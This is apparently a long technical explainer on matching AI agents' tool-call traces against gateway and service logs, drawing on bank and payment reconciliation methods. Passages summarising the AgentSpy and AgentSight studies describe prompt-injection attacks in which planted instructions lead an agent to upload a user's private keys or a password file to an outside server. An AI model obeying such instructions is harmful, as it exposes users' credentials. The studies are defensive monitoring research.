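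| Date | 0.90 | 0.10 | +3.2 | −3.2 |

If all three fields agree, the score is 17.2. Whether that is enough depends on how many invoices the transfer could belong to. If exactly one of 2,000 unpaid invoices is right, the odds for any one invoice start at 1 to 1,999, or about −11.0 on the same scale. Adding the two gives about 6.3, or odds of roughly 77 to 1, a probability of 98.7%. If the amount and surname agree but the date differs, the score falls to 10.9 and the odds are about even.

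A matching identifier has more weight than all of these together. Suppose one payer in 25 mistypes it, so m is 0.96, and an unrelated transfer has the same identifier one time in a million. Its weight is then log₂(960,000), or 19.9.

Adding the weights is valid only if the fields agree or differ independently of each other. Two siblings in the same club may share a surname, a fee and a payment date, so the second and third agreements add little evidence to the first. Agents' records have this problem more often. An agent that sends every customer the same notice produces entries that agree on the tool and the subject line whether or not they describe the same email. If subject lines agree in 99% of true pairs and 80% of false ones, a matching subject line has a weight of only 0.3. A firm would have to estimate u, the rate of agreement among false pairs, from its own agents' traffic, and estimate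 it again when an agent gets a new task.

### The identifiers of a tool call

Software creates all the identifiers in an agent's records, so no customer has to remember to type a number. Matching two records by identifier depends on which identifiers reach the second one.

Suppose an agent asks to close ticket 88 in an outside company's ticketing system. The model's reply contains the request and a tool-call ID, which the model provider's software usually generates. The harness returns the result to the model under the same ID, so that the model can match results to requests when it calls several tools at once. The harness and the model provider both have this ID, but the harness doesn't need to pass it to the tool, and a gateway in front of the tool normally doesn't receive it.

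If the tool uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a client inside the harness sends the call to an MCP server, a program that offers the tool. The Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) requires every request to have an ID and the response to repeat it, but this ID has become a weak key for matching records. In June 2025 the Model Context Protocol (2025) barred a client from using the same ID twice in one session. The revision of 28 July 2026 abolished sessions at the protocol level and requires only that an ID differ from those of the sender's other unanswered requests.

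A client that waits for each reply could give every request in a month the ID 1. The ID would still link each request to its response, but linking a line in March's trace to a line in March's gateway log would also require the client's identity and the time. An ACH trace number also has to be read with other details. A gateway that forwards calls may assign its own IDs to outgoing requests, in which case a call has one ID before the gateway and another after it. Firms will have logs from both the old and new revisions of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) for some time, since Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) described support for the new revision as still rolling out on release day. If the connection breaks before a reply arrives, a client that still wants the result must resend the request under a new ID, according to the protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), so retries can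 create duplicates.

Trace identifiers are better suited to matching. Many systems already pass them between programs in a web request header called traceparent, whose format comes from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C). The MCP specification gives this example:

00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-00f067aa0ba902b7-01

The first two characters of a W3C `traceparent` header are the format's version. The next 32 are the trace ID, which every operation in a run shares. The following 16 identify the span that made the call, and the last two hold flags, one of which indicates whether the sender may have recorded the trace. The trace ID narrows a search to one run, which may contain hundreds of calls, so a team also needs the span ID to find a single call.

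MCP puts this value in a metadata field inside the message, so a gateway has to look there to find it. The July revision reserves the field's name and requires the W3C format whenever the field is present, but it doesn't require clients to send it. The revision also requires calls sent over the web to carry headers naming the method and the tool, which, according to the Model Context Protocol, lets intermediaries inspect a call without reading its body. The request ID and most of the arguments remain in the body, so a gateway that logged only those headers would record that someone closed a ticket at 10:02 but not which ticket.

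Clients should also send their name and version with each request, but the specification warns that the protocol doesn't verify them. To identify which agent made a call, a team should match on the credentials the gateway checked rather than the name in the message.

The last identifier comes from the service that carries out the action. A ticketing system numbers each ticket and may number each change to it, and a mail service gives each message an ID. If the service returns this identifier, it does so in its reply.

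The harness can record all four identifiers. The table shows what happens to them further along.

| Identifier | Who creates it | What a gateway sees | What the outside service keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-call ID | Usually the model provider | Usually nothing | Nothing |
| MCP request ID | The client in the harness, or a forwarding gateway | The ID, inside the message | Usually nothing |
| Trace and span ID | Tracing software in the harness | Both, if the harness sends them | Rarely anything, even if they arrive |
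| Object or event ID | The outside service | The ID, if it logs replies | The ID |

### Why the link usually ends at the outside service

In the ticket example, the MCP server receives the request with its ID and trace context, then calls the ticketing company's own interface to close the ticket. The company's history records which account closed ticket 88 and when. The span ID may have arrived in a header, but the history has no column for it, so the firm can't search for it there.

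A Model Context Protocol (2026) post about the July revision describes a more complete link. With the field names standardized, a trace can follow a call through the client, the server and whatever the server calls next, and show it all in one tree. This works if every program involved passes the identifiers on and sends its spans to the same place. A firm can arrange that for its own programs, but an outside company has no particular reason to send spans to its customer's monitoring system. The W3C standard also allows a service at the edge of a network to discard an incoming trace ID and start a new one.

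One way to match the two records is for the harness to save the service's change number in the trace entry for the ticket. That number identifies the exact change in the service's history. This method fails if the service's reply never arrives, as in the earlier case of an agent that updates a ticket without learning that it has done so, or if the harness saves only the word "success". A ticket number alone may not be enough, because an agent that edits ticket 88 three times leaves three changes under that number.

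The other way is for the service to store a number that the caller supplies. The shop's processor does this with order 1047, and several banks can do it with the same end-to-end ID. Email has a similar identifier, the Message-ID header. The sender's software can create it, and the recipient's server receives it with the message, although some sending services replace it with their own. For a ticket, the MCP server could write the span ID into a field for external references, if the ticketing system has one. The firm could then start from either record and use the ID to find the other.

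A number that the caller supplies can be wrong. Suppose a person approves one email, and a faulty harness sends two under the approved email's span ID. The matching rule will accept both unless it counts repeats, as the multiset test described earlier does. A number that the service creates avoids this problem because the harness doesn't control which numbers the service issues.

### Six trace entries and six gateway entries

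In this constructed example, an agent answers customers through a gateway that forwards calls to a mail tool and a ticket tool. The harness sends span IDs with ticket calls but not with emails. It saves only whether each call succeeded, so the trace contains none of the services' own numbers. The IDs are shortened here. Each log is sorted by time, so entries on the same row may not describe the same event.

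| Agent trace | Span ID | Gateway log | Span ID |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. 10:00:05, email to Ana, "Refund sent" | none | A. 10:00:06, email to Ana, "Refund sent" | none |
| 2. 10:02:30, close ticket 88 | 90ab | B. 10:02:31, close ticket 91 | 7d02 |
| 3. 10:02:30, close ticket 91 | 7d02 | C. 10:02:32, close ticket 88 | 90ab |
| 4. 10:04:10, email to Dan, "Reminder" | none | D. 10:04:13, email to Dan, "Reminder" | none |
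| 5. 10:04:14, email to Dan, "Reminder" | none | E. 10:04:16, email to Dan, "Reminder" | none |
| 6. 10:06:40, email to Cara, "Invoice copy" | none | F. 10:06:44, email to accounts, "Invoice copy" | none |

The exact identifiers match entry 2 to C and entry 3 to B, although the gateway logged the two changes in the opposite order. The agent requested both changes at once, and they reached the gateway a second apart.

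Entry 1 has no span ID, but its tool, recipient, subject and approximate time together match it to A, because each side has only one email to Ana with that subject.

Entry 6 and F agree on the tool, the subject and roughly the time, but not on the recipient. A score would put them in the middle range, so a person has to look. Being the only two entries left doesn't make them a pair, because one could be an email that never went out and the other an email that nobody logged. The person finds in the mail tool's settings that it redirects Cara's messages to the accounts department, which explains the different recipient in F. The firm decides separately, after the entries are paired, whether to accept the different address.

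The reminders to Dan are harder to match. Entries 4 and 5 have the same tool, recipient, subject and text, and so do D and E. A common technique uses a hash of the tool and its arguments as the key, but identical calls produce identical hashes. Only the times differ, and two sensible rules for using them give different answers. Pairing in order matches 4 with D and 5 with E, with gaps of three and two seconds. Pairing the closest times first matches 5 with D, one second apart, and leaves 4 with E. If the two machines' clocks could differ by a few seconds, neither answer is certain.

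The uncertainty doesn't affect the test for occurrence and completeness, which compares the entries as multisets. There are two reminders on each side, so the test passes however they are paired. But suppose a person approved entry 4 and not entry 5, and the gateway shows that D bounced while E was delivered. The firm then can't tell whether Dan received the approved email or the unapproved one. If the gateway had only one reminder, the firm would know that one of the two was missing but not which.

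If a shop sells two identical lamps to the same customer within a minute, it can't tell the two payments apart by amount and date. Shops avoid this by giving each sale an order number before any money moves. Similarly, an agent's harness can create an ID for each call before making it, and every program that handles the call can record that ID. The harness could also save the mail service's message number from each reply, which would work as long as the gateway logged the same number.

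### What existing systems record

Some software already keeps the necessary identifiers in its own records. In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) examined OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant that can send emails, run commands and manage files on its owner's machine. They ran it on a virtual Linux computer, took an image of the disk after each action, and compared each image with the previous one to see which files had changed. They also read the source code to learn what the files meant.

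OpenClaw keeps a transcript of each conversation. A tool call appears in it with a name, arguments and an ID. A later entry gives the result, with the same ID, the output, an error flag and a time. For a shell command, the result may also include the exit code and how long the command ran. OpenClaw also writes a separate runtime log, whose entries for the start and end of a tool call contain the same call ID and an ID for the run.

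An investigator can therefore match the log to the transcript by exact identifier. Gruber and Hilgert suggest that a call in the log with no counterpart in the transcript may be a sign that someone tampered with the transcript. This is the kind of completeness check described earlier, but it is limited because the same software writes both files. The investigator also has little time to run it, because OpenClaw deletes logs more than 24 hours old when its logging system starts up or its settings change.

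The study examined only files on disk, not network traffic, so it didn't test whether these IDs would match anything in an outside record. For messages arriving through Telegram, though, the transcript includes Telegram's own message number and the sender's ID. OpenClaw therefore already keeps an outside service's identifiers for messages in one direction, from people to the agent.

OpenClaw can hand part of a task to a subagent, whose calls go into a separate transcript, so a team that loaded only the main transcript would find entries in outside records with no counterpart. Gruber and Hilgert also found that repeating a request under the same conditions didn't always produce the same actions. Asked for a reminder, the agent sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes edited a file of periodic tasks. Unlike a shop, which can predict from an order what payment to expect, a firm can't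 reliably predict from a user's request which tool calls should follow, so it has to match calls with calls and not requests with outcomes.

*Auditable Agents* precisely defines the two measures of a record mentioned earlier. Action Coverage Rate is the share of relevant actions for which at least one field survives in the record. Record Fidelity is the share of necessary fields that survive for each action in the record, averaged over those actions.

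The six trace entries above would score well on both coverage and fidelity. If the gateway missed nothing, coverage is six out of six. The paper defines the necessary fields as the smallest set that lets a reader reconstruct what the action did in the outside world. If those are the tool, the target, the content and the time, fidelity is also 100%, yet the two reminders still can't be paired. A reader needs an ID only to tell an email from another one like it, so a firm that intends to reconcile should add the call's ID to the list. Entries 2 and 3 then have five fields out of five and the other four entries have four, so fidelity is (2 × 1 + 4 × 0.8)/6, or about 87%.

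The paper defines both measures but doesn't report either for any system. Its measurements address related questions and all come from tools its authors built. A scan of six open-source agent projects produced 617 security findings, which the paper treats as indirect evidence that the projects would also keep poor records. A program that intercepts each tool call and records its name, arguments, output and time added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call over 1,000 calls. Since a model typically takes between one and thirty seconds to respond, this delay is a weak reason not to record calls in full.

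A third experiment removed every agent's name and tested whether an auditor could still work out which agent wrote which part of a text. It used a method that hides a statistical signal in the text each agent writes. This method attributed only 21.5% to 24.5% of the material to the right agent, though the methods it was compared against attributed at most 4.2%. The experiment did not test whether an auditor could tell which log entries belong together.

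A firm could estimate coverage on a real system by matching the trace against a gateway's log and counting the gateway entries that have no match, if its keys are good enough to identify those entries.

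## What if one record on one side stands for many on the other?

Matching by identifier is simplest when each entry has one counterpart. Entries on a shop's bank statement rarely do, because a processor's deposit, called a payout, usually combines many sales, as in the lamp example. An agent's records have a similar problem, since a single command can cause dozens of network connections and file changes.

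### Three sales, a refund and one deposit

In a constructed example, a shop makes card sales of 120.00, 80.00 and 45.50 and refunds 20.00 to an earlier customer. The processor charges 2.9% plus 0.30 on each sale and nothing on the refund. The bank statement shows one credit of 217.48.

| Item | Gross | Fee | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sale 1 | 120.00 | 3.78 | 116.22 |
| Sale 2 | 80.00 | 2.62 | 77.38 |
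| Sale 3 | 45.50 | 1.62 | 43.88 |
| Refund | −20.00 | | −20.00 |
| Payout | 225.50 | 8.02 | 217.48 |

A clerk who searches the statement for 120.00, or for the day's takings of 245.50, finds nothing. To explain the deposit, the clerk has to know which items went into it.

Many processors supply that list in a settlement report. Stripe's *Payout reconciliation report* has a row for each transaction with its gross amount, fee, net amount and the ID of the payout that included it. The clerk matches the payout to the deposit, selects the rows with that payout's ID and checks that their net amounts add up to 217.48. The clerk can also use each row's own identifiers to match individual sales to the ledger. Adyen uses batch numbers in the same way, and a batch's net credits minus its net debits should equal the payout. In either case, a missing row usually makes the total wrong.

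No such list can exist for Stripe's manual payouts, which let a merchant withdraw any amount up to its balance whenever it likes. For these, Stripe's *Payout reconciliation* says the company "can't identify which transactions are included in each payout". If a merchant takes 1,000 out of a balance of 5,000, the money doesn't come from any particular sales. The merchant can instead treat its Stripe balance like another bank account, with sales going in and payouts going out, and reconcile that.

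A deposit is harder to match when it covers specific items but nobody has sent a list of them. A customer might pay five invoices with one transfer and forget to say which five. The clerk then has to look for a group of invoices that adds up to the deposit.

### Searching for a group that adds up

Wu, Torres and colleagues (2025), in *The Subset Sum Matching Problem*, a paper from researchers at the bank J.P. Morgan, turned this search into a formal problem. The input is two lists of amounts, a and b, and a tolerance ε. A match takes at least one amount from each list, and the two subtotals may differ by at most ε:

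|sum of the chosen a's − sum of the chosen b's| ≤ ε

In the paper's example, 5.4 on one side matches 1.1, 2.8 and 1.5 on the other. A solution is a set of matches in which no amount appears twice, though amounts may stay unmatched.

There may be many possible solutions, so the researchers score each one by adding the number of amounts it covers to the number of matches it contains. Suppose both lists contain 50 and 30. Putting all four amounts into one match scores 4 + 1 = 5, while pairing 50 with 50 and 30 with 30 scores 4 + 2 = 6. Counting the matches therefore favours small groups, which are easier to explain to an auditor.

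Even deciding whether a single match exists is NP-complete, which means anyone can check a proposed match quickly but no known method finds one quickly for every input. The proof uses subset sum, the older problem of deciding whether some of a list of whole numbers add up to a given target, which is already known to be NP-complete. If list a contains only the target, list b contains the numbers and ε is zero, a match exists exactly when some of the numbers add up to the target. A fast method for matching would therefore also solve subset sum quickly.

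The researchers tried three solvers:

- Integer programming describes the task with yes-or-no variables, such as "amount 7 belongs to match 2", and passes it to a commercial optimiser. It finds the best possible solution if it has time to finish.
- The search solver saves the subtotals of part of the longer list in a lookup table. It then runs through the remaining combinations and looks up whatever amount would complete a match. For two lists of 20 this takes about a million steps, where comparing every group on one side with every group on the other would take about a trillion.
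- Dynamic programming rounds the amounts to whole numbers and builds a table of the totals that the first item can reach, then the first two, and so on. With items of 3 and 5, the reachable totals are 3, 5 and 8. The table grows with the size of the amounts as well as their number.

The last two look for one match at a time, remove its amounts and search the rest. This is quick, but an early match can use up amounts that a better solution would have used.

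For the benchmark, Wu and colleagues generated ten random problems of each kind and gave the solver 90 seconds for each. The table gives average scores for amounts between −100 and 100. An entry of "at limit" means the solver ran out of time in at least some runs and returned the best solution it had found.

| Amounts per side | Tolerance | Integer programming | Search | Dynamic programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
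| 10 | 1 | 22.5 in 1.5 s | 18.8 in 0.03 s | 19.1 in 0.03 s |
| 30 | 1 | 74.7 at limit | no result | 64.9 in 0.09 s |
| 100 | 1 | 244.7 at limit | no result | 233.0 in 3.3 s |
| 20 | 0.0001 | 3.5 at limit | 28.3 in 26 s | 27.2 in 0.2 s |
| 100 | 0.0001 | 2.7 at limit | no result | 209.6 in 21.5 s |
| 20 | 0 | 0.0 at limit | no result | no result |

Integer programming did best with a loose tolerance and very badly with a tight one. Doubling its time limit helped only modestly. The search solver failed at 30 or more amounts a side. Dynamic programming handled 100 a side, which should cover most of the bank's cases, since the researchers report that a majority involve fewer than 100 items. However, it slows down when the amounts are large. In a separate test on whole numbers, with 10 amounts against 20, widening the range from ±100 to ±1,000,000 raised its average time from 0.03 to 17 seconds.

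### A sum can come out right by accident

The benchmark measures how much a solver can match, not how much it matches correctly. The amounts were random and independent of each other, so any match between the two sides was a coincidence. Yet with 100 amounts a side and a tolerance of 0.0001, dynamic programming scored 209.6. Each match uses at least two amounts, so that score means it matched at least 140 of the 200 on average.

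The shop's deposit can go wrong in the same way. Suppose the settlement report is missing and the shop has one more unpaid sale, of 24.90. The fee on it is 1.02, which leaves 23.88. The sale of 45.50 less the refund of 20.00 also leaves 23.88, after the fee. The deposit of 217.48 therefore has two perfect explanations:

- 116.22 + 77.38 + 43.88 − 20.00
- 116.22 + 77.38 + 23.88

If the clerk picks the wrong one, the ledger shows the 24.90 sale as paid and leaves the 45.50 sale and the refund open. The total outstanding is 23.88 either way, so it doesn't reveal the mistake. If the processor has lost the 24.90 sale, the shop will stop looking for it.

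With enough open items, some different groups of items must have the same total. Twenty items form 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 non-empty groups. If the items are all positive amounts with two decimal places and add up to less than 10,000, every group's total lies between 0.01 and 9,999.99. That allows only 999,999 different totals, which is fewer than the number of groups.

That argument guarantees only one clash, but there are usually far more because subtotals bunch in the middle of the range. As a rough estimate, if the 20 amounts are spread evenly between 0 and 500, six or seven groups will match a deposit of about 2,500 to the cent. With only eight such amounts and a deposit near half their total, the chance of an accidental match falls to about one in 400. Narrowing the pool first, for instance to one customer's invoices or one processor's sales for the week, therefore helps a great deal. A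 cautious team would also have its software check for a second matching group before accepting the first.

Commercial software offers grouped matching with restrictions. Workday can reconcile several supplier payments with one bank line, or many payments with many lines when a bank settles them over several days. It automatically accepts a difference in amount only when matching one entry with one other. That limit is sensible, because a tolerance of five cents either way would turn the six or seven accidental matches above into about seventy. Workday's many-to-many rules can't be limited to a range of dates, so an administrator who needs to match across several days has to leave the date out. The software then considers every outstanding item unless other criteria narrow the pool.

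### One command, thirty-five connections

A coding agent does much of its work by running commands and short programs, each of which the harness records as one step. In *AgentSpy*, Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) compared these steps with what the computer actually did. They ran an agent in an isolated virtual machine and recorded network traffic and the system calls made by the agent and every program it started. System calls are the requests that programs make to the core of the operating system (the kernel) to start another program, open a file or connect to a network.

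In one task, the agent had to find the invented entries in a bibliography. It ran a few lines of code to look up seven titles in Crossref, a database of academic publications. The harness's record, which the paper calls the trajectory, has one action for this lookup, while the kernel's record has 35 connections to Crossref, or five per title. A program may open several connections for one request, for example when it tries more than one network address, so Crossref's own log might show a third number.

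The agent later ran a script meant to search Google Scholar. The trajectory again has one command, along with an error message. The kernel's record confirms that the script read its own file but contacted no host. So a command can also produce fewer events than its name suggests.

The researchers constructed an attack by adding a line to the agent's instructions that told it to run a script that supposedly refreshed a cache. The script uploaded the user's private keys, which give access to other computers, and then ran the check that the user expected. The trajectory has one successful tool call. The kernel's record shows a file-transfer program opening a private key and then connecting to an outside server. A firm that matched commands with commands would find no break, because the script did run.

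AgentSpy catches such cases with rules about single events, such as "never open a private key", so it doesn't need to know which command caused an event. In 25 test runs with malicious instructions of five types, the agent carried out the attack 18 times, and AgentSpy raised an alert on 14 of them. It raised no alerts in the 7 runs where the agent didn't carry out the attack, or in 25 runs without a malicious instruction. In all four attacks it missed, the agent changed settings inside its own working folder, where the rules permit changes.

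To compare whole runs, AgentSpy counts how often each run used each command, file and host. It leaves out which process did what, because process numbers change from run to run. In 92.2% of comparisons across 77 tasks and three models, repeated runs of the same task resembled each other more than runs in a set that mixed in another task. The counts help a developer find an unusual run, but an auditor can't tell from them alone which tool call was responsible for a connection.

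The counts also vary too much to serve as an expected total. In three runs of the bibliography task, all of which passed its tests, the agent connected to Crossref 145, 125 and 165 times.

### Why adding up doesn't work for actions

Bank reconciliation can find the group of records that makes up a deposit by checking which amounts add up to it, but most agent actions have no amounts. If three commands ran at the same time and together caused 35 connections, there are 3³⁵ (about 50 quadrillion) ways to divide the connections among the commands, and no total to rule any of them out.

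Without amounts to compare, software can fall back on circumstantial evidence. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that reads both the agent's traffic with its language model and the kernel's events. It links an event to a model reply if a descendant of the agent's process caused the event, if the event came within 100 to 500 milliseconds of the reply, or if a detail of the event, such as a file name, matches the reply's text. In a test where a hidden instruction on a web page made an agent send a password file to an outside server, the program merged 521 events into 37, and a second language model recognised an attack from the result. The paper doesn't report how often the program assigned an event to the right reply.

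Matching records by timing or by process descent fails when work is delayed. Suppose an agent adds an hourly job to the computer's scheduler. The scheduler starts the job long after the agent has finished, and the job isn't a descendant of the agent's process. In *AgentLoupe*, Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026) use this case to argue that the link between records has to be stored when the event happens, not guessed afterwards.

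### Giving each action its parent's number

Stripe's itemised report groups transactions by payout without a search because each row includes the payout's ID. Similarly, each event in an agent's records could include the ID of its parent, the action that caused it. Some systems already do this in part.

Anthropic and OpenAI both let a model write a short program that makes many tool calls. In Anthropic's version, each call has a field with the ID of the code run that made it. In OpenAI's, each call has a caller ID that matches the program's own call ID. A harness that keeps these fields can group 50 database queries under the exact program that made them, even if two programs ran at once. But the fields describe only the tool calls, so they can't be used to group what each tool did after it was called.

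The trace context covered earlier, carried in the traceparent field, can extend the chain to other programs. Anthropic's developer kit, whose tracing is still in beta, passes it to the process that runs the agent, so the agent's run appears under the operation that started it. GitHub's *Built-in telemetry support* describes an option to send the same context with messages between its command-line agent and an application, so the application's handling of a tool call appears under that call. An ordinary shell script, however, starts other programs and changes files without recording a parent operation.

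Bao and colleagues move the labelling into the kernel, where scripts can't avoid it so easily. Their program labels each new request to the model. A process passes its label to any process it starts and any file it writes, and a process that later opens the file gets the label too. In their test of the scheduler case, an agent wrote a malicious script and scheduled it. When the scheduler later ran the script, the label on the file linked the resulting network connection to the agent's original session. The tool slowed the agent by at most 8% on average in three kinds of task. *Agent-Warden* (2026) also tracks links that pass through a file to an unrelated process, but covers only processes and ordinary files.

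A label can spread too far, for example when a backup program opens a labelled file, picks up the label and makes the night's backup look like the agent's work. Bao and colleagues try to limit this with expiry times and lists of items to ignore, but their evidence consists of two case studies, and they have not measured how often labels spread wrongly or go missing. In the scheduler test, five exchanges with the model shared one label, so the label identifies the session but can't by itself show which of the session's tool calls caused an event.

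None of these labels automatically reaches an outside service. Suppose an agent makes one call to a mail tool, which sends a notice to 200 customers. The gateway then has one entry for the mail service's 200. If the mail tool attaches the call's ID to each message and the service stores it, the firm can group the 200 entries as a shop groups the sales in a payout. The reverse happens when a harness collects ten database changes and sends them as one request. The gateway then has one entry for ten lines in the trace, and each of those lines needs the request's ID.

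Unlike a payout total, a parent ID doesn't show when a record is missing. If a settlement report omits the 80.00 sale, its rows add up to 140.10, and the clerk can see that they fall 77.38 short of the payout. If the mail service's log omits one of the 200 messages, the other 199 still have the right parent ID and nothing looks wrong, so the trace also has to record how many messages the call should have produced.

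### Actions that do have amounts

For a few kinds of action, the records on one side have quantities that can be added up and compared with a total on the other. A database reports how many rows each command changed. If an agent's trace has three commands that changed 120, 75 and 5 rows, and the database's history shows one transaction with 200 changed rows, the three commands probably belong to that transaction. Similarly, orders for 10, 25 and 15 units of the same part may arrive as one delivery of 50. Model providers bill by the token, a short piece of text, so a firm can add up the tokens its harness recorded and compare the sum with a day's bill.

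Small whole numbers produce even more accidental matches than amounts of money do. Six commands that each changed between one and ten rows form 63 non-empty groups, but no group can total more than 60 rows, so at least two groups must have the same total. Token counts run into the thousands, so they match by accident less often. A daily bill also covers every call on the account, so a firm that knows which account and hours the bill covers normally doesn't need to search for a group.

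## How far may two records differ and still count as a match?

An invoice for 100.00 and a bank receipt of 99.98 may well refer to the same payment. Requiring equal amounts would send the pair to a clerk, whose time costs far more than 0.02. Payments teams therefore set a tolerance, the largest difference between two entries that still counts as a match. Two records of an agent's action are also rarely identical, but a tolerance suits only a few of their fields.

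### Why payments arrive a few cents off

Oracle's *Overview of Tolerance Rules*, part of the guide to its bank reconciliation software, lists rounding, exchange rates and bank fees as reasons two records may differ. Rounding can cause a difference even when both sides use the same exchange rate. In a constructed example, a customer pays three invoices of 33.33 dollars each at 0.915 euros to the dollar. The firm converts each invoice separately, rounds each result to 30.50 euros and expects 91.50. The bank converts the total of 99.99 dollars once and credits 91.49.

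Differences are larger when the firm and the bank convert currency on different days. *What is payment reconciliation and why does 1-to-1 matter?*, a guide from the payments vendor Stampli, points out that a firm can reduce them by recording the rate the bank used.

A tolerance often has two limits, one in money and one as a percentage, and the smaller one applies. In Oracle's example, the limits are 5 dollars and 1%, so a transaction must be between 99 and 101 dollars to match a bank line of 100 dollars. SAP's *Managing Payment Differences* gives limits of 100 and 2%, which allow a difference of 20 on an invoice of 1,000 and 100 on an invoice of 100,000. With only the fixed limit, the software could write off all of a small invoice, and with only the percentage, it could write off 2,000 on the large one.

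SAP sets these limits separately for the employee who handles the payment and for the customer, and a difference must fall within both. A person has to deal with anything larger, and might treat the money as a partial payment, leave the shortfall open as a new item, or write it off. They can also add a reason code, such as one for damaged goods.

The software also has to record any difference it accepts. If the firm closes an invoice for 100.00 after receiving 99.98, its books are out of balance by 0.02 until it records the loss. Microsoft's *What does the Maximum penny difference parameter do?* gives the example of a journal entry whose debit converts to 116.39 while its credits total 116.40. The system can post the entry only if the firm has allowed a difference of 0.01 and named an account for it. Oracle and Workday can automatically create a separate transaction for the difference.

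That account lets the firm check its tolerance. If 40,000 payments a month each arrive 0.02 short, every one passes, but the account shows a loss of 800. Rounding errors should fall in both directions and largely cancel, so a steady loss suggests that somebody is deducting a fee or using the wrong rate.

### The price of a loose tolerance

Continia's *Defining tolerance for reconciliation suggestions*, another vendor's guide, recommends using a tolerance to widen the search for ledger entries. A wider search also finds more wrong entries, and a short calculation shows how many.

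Suppose a firm has 500 open invoices, with amounts spread evenly over the 10,000 values from 0.01 to 100.00. A deposit arrives that belongs to none of them, perhaps because somebody forgot to enter the invoice. If amounts must match exactly, each open invoice has a 1 in 10,000 chance of matching the deposit, so the expected number of accidental matches is 500 / 10,000 = 0.05. A tolerance of 5 cents either way accepts 11 values (the exact amount, five below it and five above), which raises the expected number to 500 × 11 / 10,000 = 0.55.

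With n open items, V possible values and a tolerance of t cents either way, the expected number of accidental candidates is n(2t + 1)/V, ignoring amounts at the ends of the range.

| Tolerance either way | Values accepted | Expected accidental candidates | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.05 | 5% |
| 1 cent | 3 | 0.15 | 14% |
| 5 cents | 11 | 0.55 | 42% |
| 50 cents | 101 | 5.05 | 99% |

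With a tolerance of 5 cents, the firm has a 42% chance of finding an invoice that seems to explain the stray deposit. If the software accepts that match, it marks an unpaid invoice as paid, and the forgotten one goes unnoticed.

The scoring method from earlier gives the same trade-off in points. Suppose 97% of true pairs agree to the cent and the rest differ by no more than five cents. With the exact rule, an agreeing amount scores log₂(0.97/0.0001), or 13.2 points. With the five-cent tolerance, it scores log₂(1/0.0011), or 9.8 points. The tolerance lets the firm match the remaining 3% of true pairs on amount, but it makes every match on amount weaker evidence.

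The problem is worse because real prices aren't spread evenly. If 500 customers each pay a firm 9.99 a month, every deposit would have 500 candidates even with zero tolerance.

A tolerance is much safer when another field has already identified the pair. Jiménez Lozano and Jiménez Giraldo (2026), in *A Predicate-Based Model for Computation over State Spaces*, write a typical matching rule for a bank transaction a and an accounting record b as three conditions:

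|amount(a) − amount(b)| ≤ τ

|date(a) − date(b)| ≤ δ

reference(a) = reference(b)

The amount may differ by up to τ and the date by up to δ, but the reference must match exactly. If only one invoice has the reference on the bank line, allowing the amount to differ by a few cents adds no accidental candidates.

### An address one letter away is another person

A tolerance on amounts works because the difference between two amounts is also what the firm loses by ignoring it. If the firm treats 99.98 and 100.00 as a match, it loses 0.02. A smaller difference does less harm, so the firm can choose a limit below which it accepts the match.

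Most arguments in a tool call have no distance between them that measures how serious a mismatch is. If an agent's record shows an email to ana.lopez@example.com and the gateway's log shows one to ana.lopes@example.com, the addresses differ by one letter and may belong to two different people. Software can count the differing letters, which indicates how easily a typist could confuse the addresses but not how much harm the wrong one would do. A small difference can even be more harmful than a large one, because fraudsters register addresses that look like real ones.

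Some numbers are identifiers, so ticket 88 is not a near match for ticket 89. In the *Agent Identity URI Scheme* (2026), a proposal for naming agents on a network, an address can contain a port number, and changing the port makes it the address of a different agent. The scheme ignores capitalization in the domain name and discards any query at the end of the address, then treats two addresses as the same agent only if what remains is identical byte for byte. For agents' records, deciding which differences to remove and then requiring equality is a better model than allowing a tolerance.

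A firm also has nowhere to post an accepted difference between two addresses, as it can with a few cents.

### One call, seven fields

In this constructed example, the two records describe the same email, and somebody has already paired them by span ID.

| Field | Agent trace | Gateway log | Treatment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | send_email | send_email | Must be identical | Agrees |
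| Recipient | ana.lopez@example.com | ana.lopes@example.com | Must be identical | Break |
| Send at | 2026-03-02T09:00:00+01:00 | 2026-03-02T08:00:00Z | Normalise first | Agrees |
| Priority | Absent | normal | Normalise first | Agrees if "normal" is the default |
| Request ID | 14 | 3 | Ignore | Not compared |
| Attachment size | 1.2 MB | 1,204,551 bytes | Numeric tolerance | Agrees |
| Body | The message | The message and a legal footer | Judgement | Agrees if the firm adds the footer |

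Six of the seven fields look different, and the only difference that matters is the smallest one.

**Fields that must be identical** are those that specify what the action did and to whom or what: the tool, the recipient, the account, the file path, the region. The tool must match even if all the arguments agree, because closing ticket 88 and deleting ticket 88 may both take only the number 88. *DFAH-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents in finance, includes the tool's name in its comparison of arguments for this reason. Amounts of money usually must be identical too. Nothing between the harness and the gateway converts currencies or deducts a fee, so if an agent asks for a refund of 80.00, the gateway should also show 80.00.

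**Fields to normalise first** can state the same fact in different ways. JSON, the text format in which MCP and many other tool interfaces send arguments, allows many spellings of the same content:

{"to": "ana@example.com", "copies": 1.0}

{"copies":1,"to":"ana@example.com"}

*RFC 8785*, by Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, defines a standard form called the JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS). A program removes the spaces between elements, sorts the names alphabetically at every level, writes every number and string in one fixed way, and encodes the result as UTF-8. Both lines above then become the second one. The program leaves lists in their original order, because the same steps in a different order may be a different instruction. If a field's order doesn't matter, as in a list of recipients, the firm needs an extra rule for it.

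JCS handles only the spelling of JSON, so several differences survive it:

- JSON has no default values, so JCS can't know that a missing priority means "normal". A firm has to fill in defaults from the tool's own definition, using the version in force when the agent made the call. If a tool changes its default region from test to production, two records that both omit the region will match before and after the change, although the calls act on different systems.
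- JCS treats a time as ordinary text, so 09:00 in Berlin and 08:00 in London stay different. Reading a time and writing it back can also change the text. Rundgren and colleagues show 07:45:10Z becoming 07:45:10.000Z in this way.
- Some letters, such as é, have two encodings that look the same on screen. JCS deliberately leaves them as they are.

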